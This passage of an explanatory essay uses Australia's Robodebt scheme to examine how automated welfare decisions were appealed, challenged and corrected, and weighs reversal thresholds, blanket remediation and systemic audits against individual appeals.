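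Carney, then a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled in March 2017 that the averaging was unlawful, and did so four more times that year. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* reports the Royal Commission's finding that the tribunal was not satisfied that averaged debts were accurate in 431 cases and accepted averaging in 114. The department didn't appeal against Carney's rulings or similar later ones, and kept averaging other people's incomes. First-level rulings were private, and an appeal to the next level would have made the dispute public.

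In The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023), the manager of the department's appeals branch admits that she hadn't read a key ruling, and says her branch of 400 people couldn't read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year. The branch didn't need to read them all, but the Royal Commission found that the departments had no system for reviewing the rulings or bringing important ones to senior officials, a finding quoted in the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* (2024).

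The department paused the scheme in January 2017 to fix problems with how recipients experienced it. In April the Ombudsman concluded that it complied with the law, and the scheme resumed. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that a senior official, Serena Wilson, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during that investigation. It found that another official had misled colleagues while they prepared the original Cabinet proposal, and cleared the other four people of corrupt conduct.

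The Robodebt scheme ended in late 2019, after the government's Solicitor-General advised that aspects of the averaging broke social security law. The Royal Commission called it "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", as quoted in the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

A threshold for reversals could have stopped Robodebt much earlier. The tribunal rejected averaged debts in 431 of 545 rulings, or 79%, so a threshold of 15 reversals in 20 rulings would probably have triggered a pause. But someone would have had to group the cases, and the tribunal hadn't labelled them as Robodebt cases, so the Royal Commission's staff had to find them afterwards.

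Limiting automated decisions based on the number of appeals would have done almost nothing. Carney estimated that only about one debt in 2,000 reached the tribunal, and the count of 545 rulings puts the figure at about one in 1,500. Even if the department had been charged A$1,000 for each ruling, it would have paid A$545,000, compared with the A$1.75 billion that the government initially had to repay or write off. The 2017 pause also shows that stopping the software isn't enough if officials can restart it without settling whether it is lawful.

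### Correcting everyone affected

After Robodebt, the government cancelled every demand that relied on averaging and repaid the money it had collected, whether or not the person had appealed. The invented agency could do the same for claimants like Ruth. If 40 people a month had lost their payments over two years because of the staff manual's mistake about late pay, 960 people would be affected. Checking the dates in every case, at ten minutes each, would take 160 hours. If the agency waited for appeals and 75% of them appealed, reviews would take 720 hours and the other 240 people would get nothing.

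Old records may not contain the necessary dates. Between 2004 and 2020, Australia's benefits agency had to assign earnings to particular fortnights, although payslips often didn't show which days people had worked. It sometimes assumed the dates, which led to small overpayments and underpayments. Carney reports that after a court confirmed the practice had been unlawful, the government chose a A$286 million reparations scheme instead of trying to resolve every case individually.

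Many people whose payments were cancelled under the Targeted Compliance Framework had to produce detailed historical documents to get their money back, according to Shepparton News. That puts the burden of an official mistake on its victims, and people who have lost their papers may never recover what they are owed. The agency should first search its own records and contact employers.

An agency also needs a rule for deciding when one successful appeal proves a wider fault, since a single tribunal member can be wrong. The Australian Federal Court, quoted by the Commonwealth Ombudsman, said the government could have avoided the distress by following the tribunal's Robodebt decisions or appealing them to a court. The same choice would suit the benefits agency. If it lost on a point that affects other people, it would have to either correct all their cases or appeal promptly and stop making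 similar suspensions until the court ruled.

### Reviewing systems or single cases

Douek (2022) argues in *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* that correcting individual errors is too limited a way to govern online platforms. Companies make the important choices before any single post is in dispute, for example when they design their automated filters. An appeal can restore one post without changing the filter. Douek proposes that regulators require annual moderation plans, compliance reports, quality checks and audits. Carney reaches a similar conclusion about welfare. Australia now publishes first-level tribunal rulings against agencies, and the new tribunal's leaders can refer systemic problems to ministers. But Carney points out that a problem still has to produce enough appeals for the tribunal to notice it.

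Kate Klonick, another law professor, replied to Douek in *Of Systems Thinking and Straw Men* (2023). She concedes that individual remedies often come too late and achieve too little. But she argues that individual decisions are part of the system, and that users could lose procedural protections that took years to win if the two approaches are treated as alternatives. She also doubts that more reporting would stop companies from appearing accountable without being so, and warns against giving a government agency power over the "quality" of speech moderation. That danger is much smaller in welfare, where the government already makes the decisions and an auditor would be checking the government.

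Ruth still needs an appeal because a random audit of 250 suspensions has only a one in 40 chance of including hers. The 250 wrongly suspended people who don't appeal depend on the audit to expose a fault their cases share. Landau and colleagues add a limit that applies before any appeal or audit: the government shouldn't use an AI system to make decisions about individuals if the system's design makes those decisions impossible to contest.
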